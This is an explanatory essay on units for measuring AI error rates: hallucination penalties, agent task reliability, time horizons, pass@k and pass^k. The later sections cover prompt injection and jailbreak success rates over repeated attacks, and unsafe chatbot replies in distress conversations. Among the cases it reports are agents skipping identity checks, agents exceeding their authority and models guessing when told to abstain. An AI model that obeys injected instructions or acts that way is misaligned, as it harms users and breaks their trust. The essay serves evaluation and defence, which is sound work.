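Models often guess when told not to. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the original AA-Omniscience questions despite being told to abstain when unsure. Training that rewarded guessing could explain this, but a model that overestimates its chance of being right would do the same under any scoring rule.

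### Penalties for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose changing the main tests so that the prompt states a confidence threshold, t. The model should answer only if its chance of being right is above t. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If a model's chance of being right is q, answering earns it q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) points on average, which is above zero exactly when q is above t.

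The penalty for a wrong answer is one point at a threshold of 50%, three at 75% (the paper gives two, apparently by mistake) and nine at 90%. Some school exams have used similar rules, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. AA-Omniscience's Net Score uses a penalty of one, so answering raises the expected score whenever the model is more likely to be right than wrong.

On SimpleQA, o4-mini gives two more right answers per 100 questions than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but also 49 more wrong ones. If a right answer earns one point, a penalty of more than about 0.04 points per wrong answer reverses their accuracy ranking. o4-mini is the better model only if the benefit of one right answer outweighs the harm of roughly 25 wrong ones.

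The four models on AA-Omniscience are harder to rank. The table below rescores them per 100 questions with different penalties.

| Penalty per wrong answer | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Carbon | Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 65 | 58 | 48 |
| 1 | 46 | 48 | 54 | 46 |
| 3 | 2 | 14 | 45 | 42 |
| 9 | −130 | −88 | 18 | 30 |

Fable 5.1 ranks first with no penalty, Carbon with a penalty of one or three, and Argon with a penalty of nine. Someone brainstorming quiz answers and someone checking a drug dose could reasonably use the same data to choose different models.

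This is one of the main objections to scoring with a penalty, and Kalai and colleagues accept much of it. Ideally the penalty would match the harm that errors do in practice, but that harm depends on the question, the application and the users, so they care more about stating the threshold than about picking the right one. A good model can adjust to a threshold stated in the prompt. Without one, a model that abstains often and one that rarely does may differ only in what their developers assumed about the harm from errors. The rescored table can't show whether the models would adjust, because all four answered under the same instruction. Fable 5.1 might abstain far more often if the prompt stated a nine-point penalty for each wrong answer.

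A single penalty also applies equally to all errors, so a date that is wrong by a day loses as many points as one that is wrong by a century, unless the grader gives partial credit. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the categories of right, wrong and "I don't know" leave out degrees of error and uncertainty, as well as useful replies such as asking the user a question.

### The cost of abstaining

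A model can get a perfect hallucination rate by refusing to answer anything. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* shows that MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, on the original AA-Omniscience questions. When it didn't give the right answer, it almost always abstained or gave a partial answer. That is good behaviour, but the model is very small and probably knows few of the answers, so the 1% alone doesn't make it a useful source of facts.

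Scores that combine right and wrong answers reduce this problem but don't remove it. Jackson and colleagues note that a model that always abstained would have an index of 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested in 2025, though even the most cautious of them attempted 42% of the questions. The best models now score around 50, so a zero would no longer look impressive. In the Intelligence Index, however, a model that refused every question would have a hallucination rate of zero and so would still earn 5 of the 15 points available for AA-Omniscience, compared with about 8 for Fable 5.1.

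Reporting accuracy alongside the hallucination rate shows when a model looks safe only because it refuses to answer, but it doesn't establish how many refusals are too many. Both the Net Score and the proposed penalties treat a refusal as neutral, even though a user who gets no answer has to search elsewhere, wait for a person to help or go without.

An evaluator can account for this by penalizing abstentions. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses k points and an abstention loses b, answering is worthwhile when the chance of being right is above (k − b)/(1 + k). With k = 3 and no penalty for abstaining, the threshold is 75%. If an abstention loses one point, the threshold falls to 50%, so a model that was right to abstain at 60% confidence should now answer.

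If the penalty for a wrong answer is one point, o4-mini overtakes gpt-5-thinking-mini on SimpleQA only when the penalty for abstaining exceeds about 0.92 points. For most factual questions, a false answer does much more harm than "I don't know".

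## Errors per step, per attempt and per task

A SimpleQA question requires one answer, but an AI agent that repairs a program or rebooks a flight may take a hundred steps. Its user may also let it try the whole task more than once. Evaluators can therefore report the agent's errors per step, per attempt or per task.

If every step must succeed, the independence formula used earlier for claims also gives an agent's chance of completing a task.

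| Steps done correctly | 10-step tasks completed | 100-step tasks completed | 1,000-step tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The formula also gives the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, which is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 steps at 99.9%. Two agents whose per-step accuracy differs by less than a percentage point can therefore differ tenfold in the length of task they can complete.

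The calculation has four premises:

1. The task needs every step to be right.
2. The agent never repairs a mistake.
3. Every step is equally likely to go wrong.
4. A mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another.

None of them holds exactly for real agents, and some fail badly.

### Repaired mistakes

Suppose an agent gets 1% of its steps wrong but notices and fixes nine in ten of those mistakes. Only 0.1% of steps then leave a lasting error, so the agent completes about 90% of 100-step tasks. An evaluator who treated every wrong step as a lasting error would predict 37%.

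García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering*, measured how much models benefit from seeing and revising their work. They gave small, freely downloadable models 15 tasks with public transport data, such as cleaning a timetable. In one condition the models wrote their answer in one go. In another they had a workspace where they could inspect the files, run code and change the result. For Qwen models with more than two billion parameters, the workspace raised the pass rate by 24 to 65 percentage points.

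Some of that gain could come from seeing the input files rather than from repairing mistakes. To test this, García-Carrasco and colleagues added a condition in which the models got a summary of the files but no workspace. The workspace contributed more than the summary on 11 of the 15 tasks, so much of the benefit probably came from running and revising the work.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Princeton researchers Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents recover from broken tools by making 20% of tool calls hit a simulated fault, such as a timeout. In the published procedure, the test software retries each faulty call up to three times, so only about 2% of calls end in an error. If a task took ten calls and any such error made it fail, accuracy would fall to about 81% of its normal level. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, 12 of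 the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their normal accuracy.

Agents can evidently recover from many failed calls, although this was a mild test. A timeout also produces an error message, so an agent is more likely to notice it than a refund for the wrong amount, which usually produces none.

### Harmless steps and hard steps

Some steps can be wrong without spoiling the result. An agent may open five files to find the one it needs, and opening the other four only takes extra time. If only 20 of a task's 100 steps have to be right, an agent with 99% step accuracy completes 82% of such tasks, compared with 37% if all 100 have to be right.

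Differences in difficulty can raise or lower the task completion rate for a given step accuracy. If 99 steps of a task always succeed and the last always fails, step accuracy is 99% and the agent never completes the task. If the agent instead makes no mistakes on half of its tasks and gets 2% of steps wrong on the other half, step accuracy is still 99%, but the agent completes 57% of its 100-step tasks. The rate is higher in this case because errors cluster in some of the tasks, just as clustering reduced the share of responses with an error.

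### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

In the GPT-4o biographies described earlier, a false first sentence barely affected the accuracy of the rest. An agent's steps depend on one another much more, because each step starts from the results of earlier ones.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), a study of long sequences of simple steps, found that models make more mistakes when their context contains their own earlier mistakes. The researchers call this self-conditioning. Models kept going for longer when shown only the most recent turns. This suits tasks that need only the latest state, such as keeping a running total, but not tasks that depend on something from 50 steps ago. Telling the models to check their own work didn't fully solve the problem, and it used up more of their context window.

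*LEAD* (2026) reports that accuracy on algorithmic puzzles falls quickly as the number of steps grows, even when each step is easy. In many of these puzzles the plan is trivial or the prompt supplies it, so the failures come from carrying it out. Larger models do better on single steps, but their errors still compound. The paper concludes that models need to break such tasks into separate parts to stay accurate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, similarly wrote in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills each action requires.

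Self-conditioning also makes the average step-level error rate misleading. Suppose an agent gets 1% of steps wrong until its first mistake and 10% wrong after it, and any mistake ruins the task. It completes 37% of 100-step tasks, because nothing after the first mistake can change the outcome. But its average error rate over all steps is 4.3%, and using that rate in the independence formula gives a completion rate of about 1%. For this agent, an evaluator should use the error rate up to the first mistake. The later mistakes matter if the agent could otherwise have recovered, or if someone wants to use part of the work.

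### Time horizons

Steps are an awkward unit for comparing agents, because one agent may write a single script to do what another does in ten commands. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds a stated percentage of the time, such as 50% or 80%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure.

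1. Experts attempt the tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR averages the times of those who succeed, and estimates the time where it has no reliable measurements.
2. The agent makes six attempts at each task.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

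A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. METR counts 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, rather than as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could do them in parallel. In a single long task, such as debugging a complex system, later work depends on earlier work.

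The length of task a model can handle depends heavily on the required success rate. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that METR measured GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%. Someone who needs 80% success would therefore have to give GPT-5 tasks less than a fifth as long as the better-known 50% figure suggests.

Horizons have grown quickly since then. In late 2025, METR put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives horizons of about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months later. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model completed so many of the tasks that few were left to show its limit. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable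 with that set of tasks. Of the 228 tasks, 31 take a person eight hours or longer, and METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of those.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America (*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models did worse when the work required judgement. In one task, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful.

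The growth rate of time horizons is better established than any single horizon. METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80% success rates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with different treatments of the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

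Horizons on everyday work may be much shorter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates with OpenAI and Google data on how AI performs inside those companies. At 80% success, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. The ratios are rough because the METR-style figures are extrapolated from a different index of model ability. A gap in this direction is plausible because METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that agents do substantially worse when someone judges their work as a whole.

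METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and the result would be sensitive to broken tasks. If one task in 100 had a faulty answer key, even a perfect agent would score only 99%.

### Is the risk per minute constant?

In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that METR's results could be explained by a constant hazard rate, meaning that an agent has the same risk of failing for each minute that the task would take a person. This is the independence formula with minutes instead of steps, and it gives each agent a half-life. An agent that completes half of all two-hour tasks would complete a quarter of four-hour tasks and one in 16 eight-hour tasks.

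Under a constant hazard, the horizon at success rate s is h × ln(s)/ln(0.5), where h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is then about a third of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon about 1/69 of it, and the 99.9% horizon about 1/690. Opus 4.6, which has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, would have a 99.9% horizon of about a minute.

A constant hazard doesn't fit the GPT-5 figures well. It predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, compared with the measured 25. Success therefore declines more gradually with task length than Ord's rule implies. METR's curve, drawn through GPT-5's two horizons, gives the model a 24% chance of success on tasks four times as long as its 50% horizon, while a constant hazard gives 6%. For very reliable work, METR's curve gives shorter horizons than a constant hazard does. Extended to 99%, it gives about half a minute instead of two minutes, though neither number is a measurement.

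Success rates also vary too much among tasks of similar length for those tasks to share one hazard. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded in all six attempts on about a third, failed all six on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance, all six would succeed on only 1.6% of tasks and all six would fail on another 1.6%. Something other than length must explain most of the difference. Ord's idea could still hold in a weaker form, in which each task has its own constant hazard. This would also produce the more gradual decline, because tasks with a low hazard would keep the success rate up at long lengths.

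Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, casts more doubt on using human minutes to count chances to fail. The analysis covers 228 tasks and 26 AI models and lets difficulty for AI vary freely with human time. Difficulty was nearly flat for tasks of two to 30 minutes and rose steadily outside that range. If every human minute carried the same risk of failure, an agent that completed 95% of two-minute tasks would complete only 46% of 30-minute ones. The finding also means that raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

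Ord's rule is still useful for roughly estimating how much shorter tasks must be to make an agent more reliable. A decision that depends on 99% success would require testing the agent directly on short tasks.

### Several attempts at the same task

METR's curve gives the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Three measures describe what happens over several attempts. Suppose an agent makes n independent attempts at a task and c of them succeed. With "n choose k" for the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n, the estimates are:

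- pass@1, the chance that one attempt succeeds: c/n;
- pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds: 1 − (n − c choose k)/(n choose k);
- pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed: (c choose k)/(n choose k).

The evaluator calculates the estimate for each task and averages over tasks. If an agent succeeds on three of five attempts, for example, three of the ten possible pairs of attempts contain two successes and one contains two failures, so pass^2 is 30% and pass@2 is 90%. Squaring the 60% success rate would give 36% for pass^2, which is too high on average because it allows the same successful attempt to count twice. The estimates require n to be at least k, so five attempts can't give pass^8 without further assumptions.

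Programmers were early users of pass@k, because tests can pick out the one program that works. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 with tau-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer of an airline or an online shop and changes records in a database. An attempt succeeds only if the final database matches the correct one. Companies get the same kinds of request repeatedly, and pass^k measures whether an agent would handle one correctly every time.

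The two measures can rank agents in opposite orders. For example, one agent might have an 80% chance of success on every task, while another always solves the same 70% of tasks and never solves the rest.

| Measure | 80% chance on every task | Always solves 70% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 80% | 70% |
| pass@8 | over 99.9% | 70% |
| pass^8 | 17% | 70% |

Two attempts are enough to reverse the order, since the first agent's pass^2 is 64%.

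If a user can easily check the result, the first agent is clearly better. A programmer with a good set of tests can run it twice and get a working program 96% of the time. An attacker who needs only one success in many tries is in a similar position. Without a way to recognise success, extra attempts don't help much, and a high pass@k shows only that the attempts usually include a good answer.

The second agent is less clearly better for customer service. If 1,000 customers each make one request, the first agent fails about 200 of them and the second about 300. The total number of failures depends on pass@1, however consistent the agent is. The second agent's advantage is that its failures are predictable. If a company knows which 30% of requests the agent can't handle, it can send those to employees, and the agent will make no mistakes on the rest. To identify those requests, the company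 has to test the agent repeatedly on requests like the real ones. Without these tests, it would get more failures from the second agent and no offsetting benefit.

The choice of k is also somewhat arbitrary. If an agent has even a small chance of failing each task, its pass^k will be close to zero when k is large enough. With few tasks, one failure can also change pass^k a lot. In the study of transport data, the best model failed one of its 75 attempts, for a pass rate of 98.7%. It solved 14 of the 15 tasks in all five attempts, so its pass^5 was 93.3%. That one failure gives an error rate of 1.3% per attempt and 6.7% per task.

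### The Princeton study of agent reliability

Rabanser and colleagues published the first version of their study in February 2026, with 14 models, and a later version with 15. The models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, range from Claude 3 Haiku, released in March 2024, to Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in May 2026. The researchers tested them as agents on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require browsing, working with files and several steps of reasoning, and on 26 airline tasks from tau-bench. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in them. Each agent attempted every task five times.

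The study uses 12 measures in four groups:

- consistency: whether repeated attempts have the same outcome, take similar actions and cost similar amounts;
- robustness: how much accuracy survives faulty tools, reformatted data and reworded instructions;
- predictability: whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results;
- safety: how often the agent breaks rules and how much harm that could do.

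The overall reliability score averages the first three groups. The researchers report safety separately because a good average could hide a rare disaster.

Outcome consistency for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. With five attempts, an agent scores 1 if all succeed or all fail, 0.36 if one differs from the other four, and 0.04 if they split three to two. A mistake in the February version turned every score below 1 into zero, so it in effect reported the share of tasks on which all five attempts had the same outcome. *New Paper*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, gave a range of 30% to 75% on that basis. With the corrected formula, the range on Princeton's tracker is 0.55 to 0.87, although the later figures also include new models and other fixes to the tests.

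Before one of these fixes, some agents could succeed on GAIA without doing the task, because they could find the answers in a file on the test machine or on websites that hosted copies of the questions. The researchers closed off both sources.

#### Pass@k and pass^k on the tracker

The tracker doesn't list pass@k or pass^k, but both can be calculated for two attempts from accuracy and outcome consistency. If p is an agent's success rate on a task, the average of p(1 − p) over tasks is a quarter of one minus the consistency score. Multiplying that average by 5/4, to allow for having only five attempts, gives the amount to add to pass@1 to get pass@2, or to subtract from it to get pass^2. The table shows four agents, numbered by their rank on overall reliability.

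| Reliability rank | Accuracy (pass@1) | Outcome consistency | pass@2 | pass^2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79.0% | 0.87 | 83% | 75% |
| 4 | 79.1% | 0.81 | 85% | 73% |
| 7 | 50.3% | 0.55 | 64% | 36% |
| 13 | 52.8% | 0.73 | 61% | 44% |

The agents ranked second and fourth are almost equally accurate. The fourth has the higher pass@2, which requires at least one success in two attempts, but the second has the higher pass^2, which requires both attempts to succeed. The reversal is larger between the agents ranked seventh and 13th. The seventh has the higher pass@2, but its pass^2 is eight points lower than the 13th's.

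In the same pair, the agent ranked 13th overall is slightly more accurate and has much more consistent outcomes than the agent ranked seventh. It ranks lower because the overall score also counts stated confidence and robustness, and it did worse on both. A company that cares mostly about getting the same result every time would choose the lower-ranked agent.

#### Did reliability rise with accuracy?

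Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of large gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. They found moderate improvement on tau-bench and almost none on GAIA, where some newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were no more reliable than their predecessors. The most accurate agent on the tracker, at 80.0%, ranks third on reliability, behind agents with accuracies of 74.6% and 79.0%.

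Reliability did rise with accuracy, however, with a correlation of about 0.92 across the 15 agents on the tracker. The least accurate agent scored 16.7% on accuracy and 0.69 on reliability, while the most accurate scored 80.0% and 0.85. The gain in reliability may look small partly because of the scale. Robustness makes up a third of the reliability score, and most agents already scored above 0.9 on it, which left little room to improve.

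Two of the main measures depend on accuracy, although the researchers designed them to be independent of it. Their predictability score is one minus the average squared gap between an agent's confidence and its result, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. An agent that always claimed to be 100% confident would get a predictability score equal to its accuracy, so better accuracy alone would raise its measured reliability.

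Outcome consistency depends on accuracy in a different way. An agent that nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails has to be consistent. On the tracker, the four agents with accuracy above 74% had consistency scores between 0.81 and 0.87. The ten with accuracy between 27% and 72% scored between 0.55 and 0.73, and the least accurate agent scored 0.80. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page shows that the model completed only 20.5% of tau-bench tasks but had an outcome consistency of 0.76. Most of that consistency came from failing the same tasks every time. A consistency score is therefore hard to interpret without the accuracy next to it.

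Results also vary between types of task. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists a consistency of 0.84 on one of the two tests and 0.61 on the other. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models know more ways to approach a task. The researchers also set randomness to zero on models that have that setting, and they note that this may make agents look more reliable than they would be in normal use.

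One objection to studying reliability is that agents will become reliable anyway once they are accurate enough. Rabanser and colleagues accept this at 100% accuracy, where an agent is consistent by definition. They think agents that act alone where the stakes are high would need to succeed between 99.9% and 99.999% of the time before the pattern of failures stopped mattering, and they doubt that agents based on language models are progressing towards that level. They acknowledge that a straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in about three years, but they don't trust it because they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%.

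An agent that fails unpredictably would still be fairly safe to use if it could tell when it had failed. The study measures this by pairing successes with failures and checking how often the agent was more confident about the success. Guessing would give 50%. The agents on the tracker scored between 54% and 75%, and the most accurate agent scored 54%. 20% of that agent's results are wrong, and its stated confidence is almost useless for deciding which ones to check.

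### Partial credit

Tau-bench and GAIA give each attempt either full credit or none. An agent that changes a passenger's flight correctly but books the wrong seat fails, just like an agent that does nothing. Other tests give partial credit. García-Carrasco and colleagues mention ToolSandbox, which checks milestones along the way as well as at the end.

Suppose each task has ten milestones. One agent reaches all ten on 40% of tasks and none on the others, while another reaches nine on every task. The second agent scores higher than the first with partial credit (90% to 40%) but lower with all-or-nothing scoring (0% to 40%).

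Partial credit makes sense when a person can finish the job. A report with nine of ten tables done saves an analyst a lot of work. Partial credit makes much less sense when unfinished work does harm, such as when an agent cancels a customer's old flight but doesn't book the new one. The score also depends on how the evaluator divides the task, just as a claim-level error rate depends on how someone splits the text. If a task has ten easy milestones and one hard one, and all count equally, a weak agent can get most of the credit without completing the hard one.

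Scoring only the final result ignores how the agent reached it. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check. The task counts as a success because the customer happened to be genuine, but skipping the check could also have let a fraudster who guessed a booking number change someone else's booking.

Their study counts such violations separately, with one score for the share of tasks without a violation and another for severity. The severity score is one minus the average severity across tasks with a violation. It has the same weakness as AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate, because its denominator shrinks as the agent improves. Suppose an agent breaks a rule on ten of 100 tasks, nine times with a severity of 0.25 and once with the maximum of 1. Its severity score is 0.68. If a new version stops committing the nine minor violations,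 the score falls to zero, because the only remaining violation has the maximum severity. The study's combined safety score avoids this by multiplying the average severity by the share of tasks with a violation and subtracting the result from one. It rises from 0.97 to 0.99 in this example.

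## Safety failures per attempt, per conversation and per user

Safety failure rates are especially sensitive to the error unit because these failures often depend on what other people do. An airline agent that skips an identity check usually causes no harm, because most callers are who they say they are. An attacker whose first message fails can send another. A person in distress may exchange dozens of messages with a chatbot, and any reply could be unsafe. Serious failures are rare, but a product with hundreds of millions of users can produce many of them even at a rate that rounds to zero.

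### Attackers can try again

An attack success rate is the share of attacks that succeed. Evaluators either count every attempt separately or count a target as breached if any of k attempts works. The second rate is pass@k from the attacker's point of view, and it cannot fall as k grows.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has results in both units for indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides hostile instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email or a web page. In OpenAI's own test, where an automated attacker wrote the hostile instructions, failures fell from 3.77% of queries to 0.21% with the new model, about an 18-fold reduction.

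The second test came from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks. It used 1,810 attacks selected from the company's testing rounds in early 2026, covering coding, tool use and computer use. The attacker succeeded within 15 attempts in 27.0% of cases against GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model, and in 8.5% against Astra, an improvement of about threefold.

Part of the contrast between 18-fold and threefold comes from the choice of error unit. The table below uses the two failure rates from OpenAI's own test to show how often an attacker would succeed at least once if attempts were independent.

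| Attempts | At 3.77% per attempt | At 0.21% per attempt | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8% | 0.21% | 18 |
| 15 | 44% | 3.1% | 14 |
| 100 | 98% | 19% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 88% | 1.1 |

With enough attempts, the improvement almost disappears, although neither model has changed. At 15 attempts, however, the ratio is still 14, so if attempts are independent, the choice of unit explains only a small part of the contrast.

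The difference between the tests must matter too. If each attempt against Astra succeeded 0.21% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would be at most 3.2%, however the successes clustered, but the measured figure was 8.5%. Gray Swan's attacks must therefore have succeeded on at least 0.57% of attempts against Astra, nearly three times the rate in OpenAI's test. One likely reason is that OpenAI trained Astra against GPT-Red, the automated attacker used in its own test. Such training should help most against attacks in the same style.

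Clustering could still account for much of the rest. If attempts in Gray Swan's test were independent, the per-attempt rates would be about 2.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.6% for Astra, a 3.5-fold improvement. If instead GPT-5.6 Sol was vulnerable in 27% of the scenarios and failed on 40% of attempts in each, while Astra's few failures were scattered across scenarios, the per-attempt improvement would be about 18-fold, as in OpenAI's test. The 15-attempt figures alone are compatible with both cases.

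An evaluator can also report the average number of attempts an attacker needs to succeed. At the rates in OpenAI's test, this number rises from 27 to 476 if attempts are independent. This measure shows the full 18-fold improvement, and it is useful when attackers pay for each attempt or risk losing their account.

### Two hundred attempts against Claude

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives prompt injection success rates for much longer series of attempts. According to VentureBeat, the card breaks down the results by environment, number of attempts and safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, the success rate rose from 17.8% for one attempt to 78.6% by the 200th. With safeguards, it was 57.1% by the 200th attempt. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts.

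If attempts had been independent, an attacker with a 17.8% chance of success on each one would almost certainly have succeeded within 200. About a fifth of the attacks still failed, which shows that successes were strongly clustered, coming quickly against some targets while attempts against others kept failing. The beta-binomial model fits both the single-attempt and 200-attempt success rates with a correlation of about 0.38, slightly below the correlations Bay and Yearick found for mathematics problems.

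For Opus 4.6 without safeguards, the same model gives a success rate of about 55% within 15 attempts. This rough interpolation suggests that most of the rise from 17.8% to 78.6% happened in the first 15 attempts. An evaluator who stopped then would have found most of the weak targets.

OpenAI's 8.5% for Astra and Anthropic's 57.1% for Opus 4.6 are not directly comparable, because the first rate allows 15 attempts and the second 200, the attacks differ, and Opus 4.6 is seven months older. Anthropic's later models have also improved, and Anthropic calls Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, its most robust model to date on an external test of indirect prompt injection. Such a ranking can depend on the number of attempts allowed, because the model that best resists a single attempt may not be the one that best resists 200.

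A long series of attempts also requires a more accurate grader. OpenAI tests jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get help that a model should refuse, by giving the attacker n attempts. The model passes only if it resists all of them, so the measure is pass^k for a defender. In *GPT-5.6* (2026), an update on two earlier models, OpenAI notes that when n is large, the grader has to be right every time too. Even rare false alarms add up over many attempts, as they do over long responses.

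### What counts as an attempt

In September 2026, OpenAI launched always-on agents called dots, which run on Astra and handle email and other recurring work. In each of 100 test runs, OpenAI sent the agents 500 simulated emails, 166 of which were attacks. None of the attacks succeeded.

The denominator can be either the 100 runs or the 16,600 attack emails. The failure rate is zero both ways, but zero failures in 16,600 independent attempts would set a much lower upper limit on the true rate than zero in 100. The emails in one run were probably not independent, because an agent that has noticed several suspicious messages may treat the next one with more care. The evidence is therefore equivalent to between 100 and 16,600 independent attempts.

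A second test avoided this problem by giving the agent a fresh start for each attempt. In each chain of attempts, the automated attacker kept refining one email in response to the agent's behaviour. OpenAI counted 2,638 valid attempts across 100 chains, again with no successes. The attempts in a chain are still related, but the later ones should be harder to resist because the attacker has learned from the earlier ones.

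### Safe messages and safe conversations

A model can give unsafe replies to people in distress even without an attacker. To test for this, OpenAI simulates long conversations about mental health, emotional reliance on the chatbot and self-harm, with a simulated user who makes the conversation difficult. A grader judges every message the model writes. The published score is the share of messages that are safe, although OpenAI describes the test as checking "whether any assistant response violates policy", which sounds like a rate per conversation.

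If 99% of messages are safe and each conversation contains 30 messages, 26% of conversations contain at least one unsafe message, assuming failures are independent. Without that assumption, the share could be anywhere from 1% to 30%, depending on how the failures cluster. A reader who mistook 99% for the share of safe conversations could therefore underestimate the share of unsafe ones by a factor of up to 30.

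OpenAI published these scores in August 2026 for an updated version of GPT-5.6 Sol. The table shows what they would mean for conversations with 30 messages from the model. OpenAI doesn't give the actual length of the conversations.

| Topic | Safe messages | Lowest share of conversations with a failure | If failures were independent | Highest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 98.1% | 1.9% | 44% | 57% |
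| Emotional reliance | 96.1% | 3.9% | 70% | 100% |
| Self-harm | 90.1% | 9.9% | 96% | 100% |

OpenAI built the test around cases that its models handled badly, so these figures are not estimates for ordinary use. On self-harm, 9.9% of the new model's messages were unsafe, compared with 3.3% for the model it replaced, but OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses when it tried the new model with real users. OpenAI reports that Astra later did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all three topics.

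The independence formula also assumes that a failure is as likely at the tenth message as at the first. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions. A chatbot may point to a helpline when someone first mentions suicide but give an unsafe answer many messages later. A per-message failure rate measured in short conversations would then be too low for long ones.

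Agents show a similar pattern. OpenAI gave dots a series of related tasks in which the limits of their authority changed, often without anyone telling them. With five tasks between the first and the last, 8.6% of runs contained a moderate violation, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one. With ten, 19.7% did. A constant risk per task would have raised the rate to only about 14%, or to 16.5% if only the tasks in between carried any risk. The excess may be due to chance, or the risk may increase as the agent accumulates old information that it could misapply. No run contained a severe violation.

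*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) estimates that the company's models stayed over 95% reliable in difficult long conversations about self-harm and suicide, but it doesn't say whether the percentage is of messages or of conversations. A 95% rate per conversation would mean that 5% of conversations contained a failure, whereas a 95% rate per message would mean that about 79% did, assuming 30 messages per conversation and independent failures.

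#### Failures that no single message shows

A grader who reads one message at a time will miss some failures, because a question may look harmless to someone who doesn't know what the user wrote an hour earlier. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes changes meant to deal with such cases, including short notes that carry safety-relevant facts from one conversation to another. In tests where the risk became clear only over a long conversation, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. In tests that spanned several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant's safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

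An evaluator can still count messages in these cases, but the grader has to see the earlier messages too. When the warning signs are in a different conversation, even a conversation-level rate misses the failure, so the natural unit is the user.

### Messages and users

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how often ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress. It gave each estimate both as a share of users active in a given week and as a share of messages.

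| Sign | Weekly users | Messages | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 7 |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 3 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 5 |

The ratio of three for suicide would be higher if both figures used the same definition. The user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

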